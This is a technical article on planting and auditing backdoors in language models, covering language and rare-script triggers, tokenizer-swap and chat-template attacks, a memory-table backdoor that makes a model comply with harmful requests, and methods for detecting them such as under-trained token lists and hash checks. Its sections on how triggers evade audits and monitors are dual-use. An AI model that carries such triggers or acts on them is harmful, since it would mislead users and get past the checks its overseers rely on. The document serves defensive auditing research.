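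Clean inputs set off the backdoor less than 2% of the time in 71 of the 72 combinations. The exception was a DeepSeek model with a German trigger, at 40.5%. However, the clean test sets were in English, so a model that had learned to respond to anything other than English would also pass. The main results do not show whether Dutch text would set off a backdoor with a German trigger, which matters for the claim that the attack can target one group of speakers.

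The basic attack also transfers poorly between tasks. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, a French trigger planted with common-sense questions worked on 96.6% of those questions in French. It worked on 74.1% of science questions but only 8.4% of yes/no questions. The model had apparently learned to respond to French combined with a certain kind of question.

The method *BadLingual* is named after is meant to fix this. It starts from 100 everyday sentences in the trigger language, then adds training on altered inputs that the backdoored model would otherwise have answered normally. The table shows the average attack success rate over six tasks, without and then with the altered inputs.

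| Chat model | German | Italian | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% → 55.8% | 29.1% → 23.0% | 40.5% → 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 57.0% → 67.8% | 43.2% → 54.2% | 66.8% → 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.0% → 16.0% | 13.8% → 38.4% | 16.7% → 24.8% |

Average clean accuracy was at most 2.7 points below that of the original chat models. The extra training helped in seven cases and hurt in two. Qwen did badly throughout, and Wang and colleagues note that it often answered in Chinese regardless of the question's language. How well a language trigger works seems to depend partly on how well the model already handles that language.

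A word-level filter has little to remove when the trigger is a whole language. After ONION, the filter for improbable words described earlier, a German trigger in the news classifier still worked on 98.4% of inputs, down from 99.7%. The success rate of an inserted sentence fell from 100% to 77.5%. Language triggers were not consistently better, since on film reviews a short inserted string still worked on 93.7% of inputs after filtering, about the same as German and better than Italian at 86.7%. Translating every input into English would remove the trigger, but Wang and colleagues consider this impractical because translation loses meaning. That objection is stronger for rare scripts, where machine translation is likely to be worst.

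### Rare strings that work across languages

A backdoor with a rare string as its trigger can also spread to languages that the attacker never poisoned. Beniwal, Panda and Singh call this a cross-lingual backdoor attack, or X-BAT, in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!* (2025). They fine-tuned three multilingual models to rate the toxicity of sentences in English, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. In each run they poisoned one language by adding "cf" to neutral sentences and labelling them toxic, then tested the trigger in all six.

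The table gives average attack success rates when they poisoned 800 sentences, a budget of 3.3%.

| Model | In the poisoned language | In the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 97.5% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% | 10.9% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 74.8% | 1.2% |

Beniwal and colleagues report higher transfer figures (71.6%, 18.4% and 13.5%), but their averages include the poisoned language. Excluding that language reduces the effect for Aya from small to almost none.

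Gemma's average also combines very different results, depending on which language was poisoned. Poisoning its English data made the trigger work on 83% to 100% of sentences in the other languages, including 92.6% in Hindi. When the Hindi data was poisoned, the trigger worked on 86.6% of Hindi sentences and under 2% of all others. Llama's transfer from English was uneven, reaching 45% in German but only 4% in Italian. Beniwal and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on the model and on how much of each language was in its pre-training data, rather than on similarity of script. But Hindi is the only one of the six languages with a non-Latin script, so the experiment can't clearly separate these explanations.

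Transfer was also unstable. At a poisoning budget of 4.2%, Gemma's trigger no longer transferred from English, and its success rate was below 3% in every other language. Its success rate in English also fell, from 99.4% to 71.8%. The model may have learned a narrower rule from the additional poison, or results may vary a lot between training runs. It is impossible to tell which from a single figure for each setting.

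The study's results don't support the claim in one of its footnotes that rare tokens achieve higher success rates than frequent ones. At the 4.2% budget, "Google" had an average success rate of 98.9% in Gemma's poisoned language, against 89.2% for "cf". The rates were 92.2% and 88.0% in Llama, and 76.3% and 74.6% in Aya. The backdoor also spread to other languages better with "Google" than with "cf" in Llama, and about equally well in the other two models. In the earlier experiments on BERT, company names also worked as well as rare strings.

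A rare trigger may still help an attacker avoid accidental firing, which these success rates do not measure. With poison in Spanish, both triggers reduced Llama's accuracy on clean Spanish sentences, by 18 points for "cf" and 10 for "Google". The 4.2% budget is a share of the combined data for all six languages, so the 1,000 poisoned sentences made up at least a fifth of the Spanish data. That may explain why the drop was so much larger than in the attacks described earlier.

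The study also tried "cf" spelled in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The published results match those for the Latin spelling to the decimal in every column except the one for Hindi test sentences. Separate training runs would not normally match this closely. With English poison at the 3.3% budget, the attack's success rate on Gemma in the Hindi column was 92.6% for the Latin spelling and 0.4% for the Devanagari one. A model that had learned only the Latin spelling would be expected to show this gap, so the Devanagari results are weak evidence about triggers in another script.

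### A Latin phrase in the Gaperon models

The best-studied phrase triggers are in the Gaperon models, whose developers planted two harmless ones for other researchers to examine. For each trigger, *Gaperon* (2025) describes 25,600 English passages that switch to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. The model saw each passage once during pre-training. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) identifies the phrase that triggers French as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and reports success rates of up to 99% for the triggers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes a similar switch from English to German in Pythia, another model family.

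Planting such a trigger does not always work. Antoun and colleagues found in early tests that the released Apertus models did not respond reliably to the trigger, perhaps because the training data contained only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice.

The Gaperon trigger usually still works when its three words are reordered. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tried every order on the 8-billion-parameter model. The original order worked 98.9% of the time, four others about 96%, and full reversal 69.8%, so an auditor who had found the three words would not need to guess their order. Scrambling the phrase's nine tokens, which breaks up the words, mostly destroyed the effect.

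#### Which attention heads respond

Lasnier and colleagues asked whether the trigger uses the parts of the model that normally choose the output language. They used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. They first ran the model on English passages ending in the real trigger phrase and recorded the average output of each attention head. Then they ran it on passages ending in a fake Latin phrase with the same number of tokens, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. If the French continuation became much more probable, that head carried information about the trigger.

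They found the language heads in the same way but without a trigger, by comparing passages that began in French with passages that began in English and measuring the probability of a French continuation. They did the same for German and took the ten strongest heads from each comparison.

As mentioned earlier, the trigger and language lists shared three to six heads. The Jaccard index expresses such an overlap as the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads in the two lists together:

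3 shared heads: 3 / 17 ≈ 0.18

6 shared heads: 6 / 14 ≈ 0.43

This range covers three model sizes and both languages. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share only 0.1 heads on average. The models relied on much the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no planted trigger, so the language heads are not a by-product of the poisoning.

The overlap does not prove that the trigger needs those heads. Disabling the shared heads made German continuations less probable, whether the trigger or a German passage had prompted them, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models can produce French in other ways because their training data contained so much of it.

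#### What the language probes miss

Kulumba and colleagues studied how the 8-billion-parameter model processes the French trigger. They trained a probe for each of the model's 32 layers, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal vector whether the text is French or English. The probes recognised natural French at every layer. When an English passage ended in the trigger, the probes classified it as English through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26. They firmly classified it as French only at the last layer.

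Kulumba and colleagues found the trigger's signal at each of the early, middle and final layers where they replaced the vector at the phrase's last token. The replacement came from a run where common English words stood in for the phrase, and at each layer it removed about 95% of the shift towards French. They infer that the signal lies along a direction at right angles to the one the model usually uses to distinguish French from English.

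The evidence for that geometric claim is weaker than the evidence for the probe result. Each probe learned from only 30 pairs of sentences, while the vectors have 4,096 dimensions, which means many different directions could have separated the examples. The researchers also found that the average difference between French and English vectors is consistent only in layers 0 to 5, so the layers where the signal seems hidden have no stable French direction for it to be at right angles to. The experiment does establish that an auditor using probes like these would miss the trigger in those layers.

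#### Whether the findings conflict

The findings are mostly compatible because they concern different stages of the computation. Both studies find that the model recognises the phrase in its early layers. Lasnier and colleagues single out three heads shared between the French trigger and natural French. These heads are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes fail most clearly. Kulumba and colleagues attribute about 62% of the effect in the last layer to the MLP, which processes each token position separately. Plausibly, the model carries the signal through its middle layers in a form the probes don't detect, then uses its ordinary language components to write French.

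Kulumba and colleagues found no single component between layers 8 and 30 that clearly strengthened the French output, apart from a noisy effect in layer 17. The heads in layers 27 and 30 should have counted as such components. The studies may disagree because they used different comparison inputs and measured the output differently.

Antoun and colleagues treat the two sets of results as compatible. Their own study used sparse autoencoders, which break an internal vector down into a small number of learned features. Some features responded almost only to the trigger, and strengthening the best one at layer 15 made the model continue 95% of ordinary English prompts in French. The signal is therefore detectable in the middle layers, but the team found it by comparing prompts with and without a phrase they already knew, which an auditor looking for an unknown phrase can't do. The same five researchers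 wrote all three studies, so the account still lacks independent confirmation.

### The case for rare scripts

None of these studies' main results covers a rare script. *BadLingual* mentions 15 languages in its introduction, but its main results name only seven, all with plenty of text online. Three of these, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, appear only in the classification tests. Beniwal and colleagues leave languages with little training data to future work, and Lasnier and colleagues list their restriction to Latin script as a limitation. The argument that a rare script would make a good trigger is therefore an inference from how tokenizers split text.

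If a byte-level tokenizer learned no merges for the Limbu alphabet, the script could still give the model a clear, repeated signal. Most Limbu letters start with the UTF-8 byte pair E1 A4, which no other script uses. A ten-letter message could contain this pair ten times, and it almost never occurs in other training data. Few clean examples would therefore contradict the backdoor, and a customer's fine-tuning data would probably contain no Limbu to weaken it. A check of single tokens could also miss the trigger. The *BadLingual* results also support using a rare script as a trigger. If a model can learn to respond to German, which shares most of its alphabet with English, it should learn to respond to an unmistakable script more easily.

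One reason for doubt is that the signal is a combination of tokens, so the model has to learn the pair E1 A4 rather than a single unusual vector. Gaperon shows that a model can learn a combination of nine tokens, but its developers used 25,600 examples. Later training is also more likely to change the vectors for these tokens than the vector for an under-trained whole token. For example, fine-tuning on Georgian or Vietnamese can change the vector for E1.

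The model might also learn too broad a rule, such as responding to any long run of byte tokens. The backdoor would then fire on other rare scripts and perhaps on corrupted files. The Llama-2 model fingerprinted with random tokens had the same problem.

A model's poor command of the trigger language could limit the payload. A model that can't read Limbu could still learn to answer every Limbu message with a fixed sentence, but it would need to understand a medical question to give subtly wrong advice. Qwen's results suggest that weak handling of a language can reduce attack success even for a simple payload. But if a model already answers badly in Limbu, users and auditors may mistake the payload for ordinary incompetence.

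A trigger based on the script may also reach fewer people than the attacker expects, because someone who types Limbu in Latin letters or writes to the chatbot in Nepali would not set it off. An attacker who only wants a trigger for private use could paste in a line of Limbu, but the line would be conspicuous in an English conversation. It might also set off an alarm that monitors the model's activations, although innocent Limbu text could do the same.

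A direct test would plant the same payload in one model, using German, Hindi and Limbu in turn as the trigger, with the same number of examples for each. It would need to measure false alarms in related languages and other rare scripts as well as in English, and repeat the measurements after further fine-tuning.

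## Listing the under-trained tokens in a model's vocabulary

An auditor who has a suspect model's weights and tokenizer can list its under-trained tokens without knowing what the trigger might be. The list is a rough inventory of strings that would make convenient one-token triggers. Every step uses the tokenizer to match strings to rows of the embedding table, so the auditor needs to check the tokenizer files before the vectors.

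### Comparing the tokenizer files

A tokenizer usually comes as a few small files alongside the model's weights. These files list each token's ID, the merges in order, and the rules for normalizing and splitting text. Anyone who republishes the model can edit them without changing the weights.

*Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) showed that such an edit is enough to plant a backdoor. One version of the attack, called TFLexAttack, swaps the token numbers of two words. Suppose "good" is normally token 500 and "awful" is token 900. After the swap, when a review calls a film good, the model receives the token for "awful" instead. Another version leaves the trigger word unchanged but inserts an extra token beside it, so that the model receives, for example, an insult next to a politician's name.

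They tested the attack on older, small models such as BERT and T5. Trading numbers made three sentiment classifiers misjudge 78% to 87% of the sentences that contained the trigger words, while their scores on clean data fell by an average of 0.74 percentage points. The success rates for film reviews are all multiples of 1/32, so that part of the test may have used only 32 sentences. In translation, both versions of the attack worked every time, and the quality of translations without the trigger words did not change.

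The later steps of the audit would not find a trade like this. Token 900 now decodes to "good", and "good" encodes to 900, so encoding and decoding agree. Both vectors are well trained. If a chatbot were asked to repeat the word, its output would also look normal, because the model would copy token 900 and the altered table would decode it to "good".

An auditor can detect altered tokenizer files by comparing them with a trusted copy, ideally from the original developer. The auditor first computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. If the hashes match, the files are the same. A mismatch can be harmless, since a fine-tune may add tokens and software may save the same contents in a different layout, so the auditor then has to compare the entries one by one. New tokens at the end of the vocabulary are normal, but an old word with a new number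 is hard to explain, because the model would use the wrong vector for that word.

Huang and colleagues also suggest stricter checks on who may publish models and mass testing of uploaded ones. They concede that the testing would be expensive and could not guarantee a result. Comparing a model's files with a trusted copy, if one exists, takes almost no work.

The comparison should include the chat template, which arranges a conversation into the single text that the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that an attacker can place in this template without access to the model's training or to the servers that run it.

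### Sorting the vocabulary

The next step is the round trip described earlier, which finds unreachable tokens. For each token number i, the auditor checks whether

encode(decode(i)) = i

Land and Bartolo also set apart byte fragments, which don't decode to a valid string, so the test can't be applied to them. They recognise special tokens by their angle or square brackets and list them separately.

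Small differences in software can change the test result. Some tokenizers add a space to the start of every text, so a token without a leading space could fail the test when encoded alone. GlitchMiner, a later detection tool, avoids this problem by putting the symbol « in front of every token before the round trip. Stability AI chose to split numbers into single digits in its StableLM2 model, so tokens such as "123" should have been unreachable, but a configuration error in one version of the tokenizer made them look reachable. The auditor should therefore run the test with the same tokenizer version and settings as the deployed model.

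Land and Bartolo exclude byte fragments and unreachable tokens from the automatic steps that follow because these tokens can't be placed in an ordinary text prompt. An auditor looking for backdoors has to add some of them back later.

### Scoring each token by its vectors

In a model with untied embeddings, the score is the length, or norm, of the token's input embedding:

‖eᵢ‖ = √(eᵢ₁² + eᵢ₂² + … + eᵢd²)

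Here d is the number of coordinates in the vector. An unused token's input embedding ends up near zero or stays at its starting value, which is usually small, so the auditor sorts the vocabulary by norm and looks at the shortest vectors first. In most of the models that Land and Bartolo examined, a plot of the norms showed a separate small peak near zero, which contained the under-trained tokens.

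The norm does not flag the start-of-text marker, because the model reads it constantly.

Tied embeddings need a different score, which uses the direction that unused tokens share on the output side. If the auditor knows a few tokens that were never used, their average output embedding gives that direction:

u_ref = (1/n) × (sum of the output embeddings of the n known unused tokens)

The score is the cosine distance between each token's output embedding and this average:

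distanceᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · u_ref) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖u_ref‖)

The distance is 0 for two vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Suppose vectors have only two coordinates, and the known unused tokens are at (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their average is (4, 0). If "zib" is at (2.4, 0.7), its distance from that average is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, so it looks unused. A token "cat" at (−3, 4) has a distance of 1.6.

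The known unused tokens can be placeholders that the developers never filled, spare rows beyond the end of the vocabulary, or tokens for bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8. Thirteen of the 256 byte values (C0, C1 and F5 to FF in hexadecimal) never occur there, so a token for one of them should have had no training.

The output score also works for untied models, so both it and the norm are worth calculating. On Mistral 7B, Land and Bartolo confirmed 53 under-trained tokens using the norm and 63 using the cosine distance. They also tried to correct for a direction that all the embeddings share, which is strong in Google's Gemma models. One correction raised the count for Gemma 2B from 3,161 to 3,310, and another lowered it to 2,889. Neither was consistently better across models.

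### From a ranking to a list

A ranking doesn't provide a cutoff for which tokens are under-trained, so Land and Bartolo take the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious scores as candidates and then check whether the model can output them.

They use three prompts that would make almost any model repeat a normal token. One describes a device that echoes its input and gives a long run of identical examples. Another shows an assistant explaining what a phrase means, where a natural answer starts by quoting the phrase. The last is just the token repeated several times in a row. For each prompt the model writes three tokens, and at each of these positions they record the probability it gives to the candidate:

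qᵢ = the highest of these nine probabilities

The test confirms a token as under-trained if qᵢ is below 1%. Taking the highest value across prompts makes the test hard to fail by accident, because a model that drops a leading space or merges the token with a quotation mark in one prompt can still write the token normally in another.

The best evidence for the method comes from OLMo v1.7, because the Allen Institute for AI supplied counts of how often each token occurred in its training data. The scores tracked these counts closely, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. Land and Bartolo then ran the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. Of these, 175 were among the 993 candidates picked by input norm, so testing only the candidates, 2% of the eligible tokens, would have found 92% of the confirmed ones. Outside the candidates, the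 test confirmed only about one token in 3,000.

An auditor may still prefer to test every token, because the trigger could be one of the 16 that the cut missed. For OLMo, that means about 150,000 short prompts instead of 3,000, which is feasible for someone with the hardware to run the model.

The 1% threshold is strict, so a token that the model repeats with a probability of 3% stays off the confirmed list, even though it clearly isn't normal. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that some rejected tokens can still cause wrong behaviour. The test can also wrongly flag tokens that were present in training. The start-of-text marker in AI21's Jamba model was clearly present in training, but its highest probability in the test was about one in a hundred million, because the model never has to write it. The test can also give a wrong result if a model strongly prefers English and translates a foreign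 word instead of repeating it. For an audit, it makes sense to keep the full ranking next to the confirmed list and record each token's highest probability.

### How the count varies between models

The share of candidates that fail the repetition test differs enormously between models. The table gives some of Land and Bartolo's results from 2024.

| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
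|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 16% |
| Command R | 255,029 | 5,012 | 306 | 6% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 | 1.5% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 1% |
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 1,280 | 6 | 0.5% |

Alibaba built the tokenizer for Qwen1.5 by extending one of OpenAI's, so its vocabulary contains rare strings from OpenAI's tokenizer as well as new ones, including Korean characters that are valid but never occur in normal text. When 83% of the candidates are confirmed as under-trained, the 2% cutoff almost certainly misses others. An auditor of such a model should continue down the ranking until few candidates are confirmed.

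Jamba's count of six is misleadingly low for a different reason. The model's probabilities are often unusually close to one, which Land and Bartolo think may come from its unusual architecture, so very few tokens fall below the 1% line. They also found 1,542 untrained special tokens in its vocabulary, so it has far more under-trained tokens than the six that failed this test.

Models that share a tokenizer can still need separate lists. Command R+ has the same vocabulary as Command R but only a quarter as many confirmed under-trained tokens, and the two Gemma models differ by about as much. A list made for a model with a related tokenizer is still a good starting point. For example, the string " ForCanBeConverted" appeared in the lists for Qwen1.5, StableLM2 and Llama 3, whose tokenizers all derive from the one OpenAI used for GPT-4.

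None of these models is current, and their percentages shouldn't be applied to newer ones. Land and Bartolo publish a detailed report for each model in their code repository and have added models over time, so an auditor should first look there for a report on the suspect model's base model. If there isn't one, the auditor can generate it with the code, but for a model with tied embeddings they have to enter some unused tokens by hand.

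### Searching by uncertainty instead

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, object that methods like this one look for patterns in the embeddings that people noticed in earlier models, and could miss glitch tokens in a model that doesn't follow the pattern. Their tool searches for tokens that make the model unsure what to write next. It places token t in a prompt that requests a repetition and measures the entropy of the model's prediction:

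H(t) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every vocabulary entry v, and p(v) is the probability that v comes next. The entropy is 0 if the model assigns a probability of 1 to a single token, and about 6.9 if it spreads the probability evenly over 1,000 tokens.

Running the model on every token would make a search pointless, so Wu and colleagues estimate most of the entropies. They start from one token, t₀, and calculate the gradient g, which gives the change in entropy for a small change in that token's vector. For the 32 tokens with the nearest vectors, they use the approximation

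H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + g · (e_t − e_t₀)

The search stays among neighbouring tokens because the estimate is most accurate for small distances. The tool runs the model on the eight tokens with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest true entropy. It counts a token as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it in three different prompts.

Across ten models from five families, GlitchMiner found an average of 612 glitch tokens in its first 1,000 tries and 980 in its first 2,000. Wu and colleagues report that this is 10.5% and 10.7% more than existing methods found. They compared GlitchMiner with Land and Bartolo's method and with GlitchHunter, which looks for clusters of glitch tokens among the embeddings.

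These counts aren't comparable with those in the table above. GlitchMiner uses a looser standard for failure, since a token the model gives a 40% probability still fails if another token gets 45%. The advantage is also in speed, which matters when the number of tries is limited. An auditor who can test the whole vocabulary will find every token that fails, regardless of the order in which they are tested.

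High entropy may also be a poor guide to backdoors. If "zib" makes a chatbot write "quack" with near certainty, the entropy is close to zero, so the search does not prioritize "zib". An accidental glitch token is more likely to produce high entropy. Wu and colleagues did not test planted triggers, so the size of this problem is unknown. The tool is a useful second check on a model whose embeddings follow an unfamiliar pattern, but it should not replace the ranking.

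### When the scores fail

The usefulness of the input embedding norm depends on how the developers trained the model. The norm didn't work on the first version of OLMo, which had no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output embeddings instead. It did work on GPT-NeoX, which had partial weight decay. Developers often don't document which parameters they decay, so an auditor may have to judge from a plot of the norms whether the method works. If the plot has a single peak and no separate group of low norms, the ranking may be of little use for finding under-trained tokens.

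fi-le's *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* counts about 936 tokens with very low embedding norms in gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025. It infers that these tokens never occurred in training and that weight decay shrank their embeddings. A reader objected that developers normally exempt embeddings from weight decay. This casts more doubt on the explanation than on the list, since small starting values could produce the same cluster. Without a repetition test or token counts, these tokens are only candidates for being under-trained.

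For models with tied embeddings, known unused tokens are usually hard to find. Some vocabularies contain only the 243 bytes that UTF-8 uses, so they lack the unused bytes that would be the easiest source. Placeholder tokens are another source, but some of them have been trained. To guard against including a trained one, the auditor can use many reference tokens and check each one's distance to the average of the others. With 20 references, one odd vector contributes only a twentieth of the average, and the auditor can identify it by its distance. If no reliable references exist, the auditor has to run the repetition test on the full vocabulary.

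All of these scores measure how much training a token has had, and planting a backdoor gives the trigger more training. An attacker's fine-tuning can increase the norm of the trigger's input embedding enough to move it off the list. An auditor who has a reference model should build the list from both that model and the suspect model.

### Restoring the tokens left out

The automatic test skips tokens that are awkward to put in a prompt, but an attacker can easily use some of them. The auditor must add these back to the list, depending on what the deployed system accepts as input.

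Byte fragments should always go back on the list, because anyone can produce them by typing a character that has no token of its own, such as a Limbu letter in a vocabulary without Limbu merges. The exceptions are the thirteen byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8. An auditor can score fragments without a text prompt, since the norm and the cosine distance are computed from the weights. To run the model on a fragment, the auditor can insert its token number directly into the input.

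A missing byte token can let a user insert a control marker without typing it. StarCoder2, for example, has no token for the byte F1. No currently assigned character uses that byte, but people can still put it into text, and the tokenizer then replaces it with the end-of-text marker.

Users can't enter an unreachable token into a chatbot that accepts only text and always runs the same tokenizer. Llama 2, for example, has one token for the letter "a" and another for the byte 0x61, which encodes the same letter, but text always produces the letter's token. Some model servers, however, accept token numbers in place of text, so their users can send any entry in the vocabulary. A software update can also change how the tokenizer splits text, as happened with OLMo, and make an unreachable token reachable. A backdoored model could also write an unreachable token itself, since it chooses its output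 by number, and then read it back as part of the conversation.

Users can reach special tokens only if the system converts typed markers into them. Some systems do this, while others split the markers into ordinary characters. The auditor can check by sending each marker through the real interface and looking at the token IDs that reach the model. If the system converts markers, the list should include the spare special tokens, because an attacker could train a payload into one with little risk that a user would trigger it by accident.

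### Backdoors outside the vocabulary

Even a complete list covers only the tokens in the vocabulary, and some recent models also look up learned values for short runs of tokens. DeepSeek's design for this is called Engram. At each position, the model takes the last two or three tokens, uses a fixed formula (a hash function) to turn them into row numbers, and reads those rows from a large memory table. It then decides how much of the result to use. In simplified form:

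k = W_k m

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(k) / √d )

change to h = α W_o m

Here m is the content of the rows, h is the model's internal vector at that position, and W_k and W_o are matrices learned in training. The function norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. So α acts as a gate that lets the memory through when it suits the context. Engram also blends in the values from neighbouring positions.

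In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in this memory system and left the rest of the model, including the vocabulary embeddings, unchanged. They first tested a model with 14.2 million parameters that sorted sequences of made-up tokens into five classes. With the trigger, the model output the attacker's class 96.6% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the same inputs without it. When they froze the memory table and changed only the parameters that process its contents, such as W_k and W_o, the attack still succeeded 90.3% of the time.

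They then traced how the backdoor worked. With the trigger still in the input, they replaced the values read from memory with those of the clean model, and the success rate fell to 0.15%. Closing the gates had nearly the same effect. In both cases, the rest of the model still received the trigger but did not respond to it.

The larger test used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter open-weight model that Alibaba released in August 2026. Its memory system is related to Engram and has a table of about 51 billion parameters. The trigger was a meaningless string of letters and digits, and the payload was compliance with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. Fogel and colleagues trained separate versions for two sets of requests.

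| Condition | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, trigger present | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, trigger present | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The attack was less reliable in Qwen than in the small model, and a test of 50 requests has a margin of error of several points. With a different trigger, the rate on HarmBench was 67.0%. The experiments that traced the mechanism cover only the small model, so the backdoor may work differently in Qwen.

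An audit of the vocabulary would miss both backdoors because the tokenizer and every token's vectors are unchanged. Extending the audit to the memory table would not solve the problem. In the small model, a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens allows a million pairs, which share 8,191 rows in each hash table for pairs. About 122 pairs therefore lead to the same row, so an odd-looking row doesn't identify a trigger. In the Qwen attack, the table has no altered rows. Fogel and colleagues changed only six tensors (blocks of parameters) that process the table's output, which make up 0.019% of the model's parameters.

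Comparing files works here if the comparison covers the weights as well as the tokenizer. Fogel and colleagues provide a program that checks the hash of every model file against a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the clean Qwen model and rejected the backdoored one. The check offers no protection if the publisher signed a model that was already backdoored. A legitimate fine-tune would also fail the check, because its weights differ from the original. The auditor then has to compare the suspect model with its reference model tensor by tensor. Six changed tensors would be obvious in an otherwise identical model, but not after a full fine-tune, which would change nearly every tensor.

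## Finding rare tokens that fine-tuning has changed

Fine-tuning that plants a backdoor can quickly move the trigger off the list of under-trained tokens. If the trigger is "zib", 500 steps of Adam on data that contains it, at a learning rate of 0.00002, can move each coordinate of its input embedding by about 0.01. An embedding with 4,096 coordinates that starts close to zero can then reach a length of about 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64.

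The auditor can compare the lists of under-trained tokens from the base model and the suspect model, looking for tokens that appear only on the base model's list. These tokens would be expected to remain under-trained in the suspect model, but something has trained them.

In a model with untied embeddings, this check can be very precise. Only weight decay changes the input embeddings of tokens that are absent from the fine-tuning data, so all these rows shrink by the same factor and keep their direction. Suppose the base model has 1,000 under-trained tokens, and 900 of their rows have shrunk to 98% of their original length without changing direction. The other 100 tokens almost certainly occurred in the fine-tuning data, unless somebody edited their rows directly. The auditor has to allow for small rounding differences if the publisher stored the weights at lower precision. The test doesn't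 work with tied embeddings, because updates from the output side move every row.

A changed row shows that a token was used in training, but it doesn't show that the token is a trigger. A harmless fine-tune on forum posts could train " TheNitromeFan", and one on program code could train many odd strings. But a lot of harmless training never reaches the rarest tokens. For example, Rakuten 7B extends Mistral 7B's vocabulary for Japanese and was trained further, yet Land and Bartolo found " febbra", a fragment of the Italian word for February, under-trained in both models.

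### Why the reference must be the exact base

A model with the same tokenizer is a poor substitute for the base model. The table shows how many under-trained tokens Land and Bartolo confirmed among the 999 candidates they tested in each of four models that use GPT-2's tokenizer.

| Model | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 49 |
| GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | 200 |

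Suppose an auditor compares a clean copy of GPT-2 XL with GPT-J. At least 133 tokens on GPT-J's list of under-trained tokens will be missing from GPT-2 XL's list, and each will look as if somebody has secretly trained it. These tokens, which include the well-known glitch token " SolidGoldMagikarp", are false alarms caused only by differences in the models' original training data.

A larger or smaller model from the same family isn't a safe reference either, because its list of under-trained tokens can differ as much as the two Gemma models' lists. If the exact base model is unavailable, a missing token is worth testing but doesn't prove that fine-tuning changed it.

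### Embedding purification

Even with the right base model, a long list of changed rows needs some order. Sorting by the size of the change would put many common words near the top, because their vectors move in almost any fine-tune. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, correct for this with a method they call embedding purification. They developed it for BERT, and it gives each word the score

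scoreᵢ = ‖eᵢ(suspect) − eᵢ(base)‖ / log max(fᵢ, 20)

Here fᵢ is the number of times the word occurs in a large sample of normal text. Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the change in an ordinary word's vector grows roughly with the logarithm of its frequency. A trigger breaks this pattern because it appears far more often in the poisoned data than in normal text. The minimum of 20 keeps the divisor from getting close to zero for the rarest words.

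Suppose the vectors for "the" and "zib" both move by 0.69. If "the" occurs a million times in the sample, its score is 0.69 / 13.8 = 0.05. If "zib" occurs five times, the minimum applies and its score is 0.69 / 3.0 = 0.23.

In a backdoored BERT model that classifies film reviews, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and the other words scored below 0.1. The gap is wide, but it comes from one example. The method resets the 200 highest-scoring rows, less than 1% of BERT's vocabulary, to their original values, so it doesn't rely on a cutoff score.

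Along with this reset, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the model's other weights with those of the original BERT, then fine-tuned the mixture on a small set of clean examples. Across seven attacks on film reviews, the average attack success rate fell from 100% to 16.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.5%. Fine-tuning on clean examples without the mixing or the reset left every attack's success rate at 100%. These results are for all three steps together, so they don't measure how reliably the score identifies a trigger.

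To use the score on a current language model, the auditor would have to count tokens with the suspect model's tokenizer, since a word count leaves out byte fragments. Nearly all under-trained tokens would fall below the minimum count of 20 and share the same divisor. The score would therefore rank those tokens only by how far their vectors had moved.

The score is probably less useful when the trigger is a rare script. The byte E1, for example, is common in other languages, so its divisor would be large. Its vector might also have moved very little if the model learned in its later layers to respond to the pair E1 A4.

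### Why Backdoor Token Unlearning needs the training data

A trigger's vector seems to move mostly because the token predicts the answer, rather than because it appears often. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* describes an experiment that inserted trigger tokens into 5% or 10% of the training examples, with or without changing the labels. When only the embedding layer was trainable, the vectors moved much further if the labels had changed, while the number of insertions made little difference. This is encouraging for auditors, because the vector of a username that happens to appear in harmless data should move less than a trigger's.

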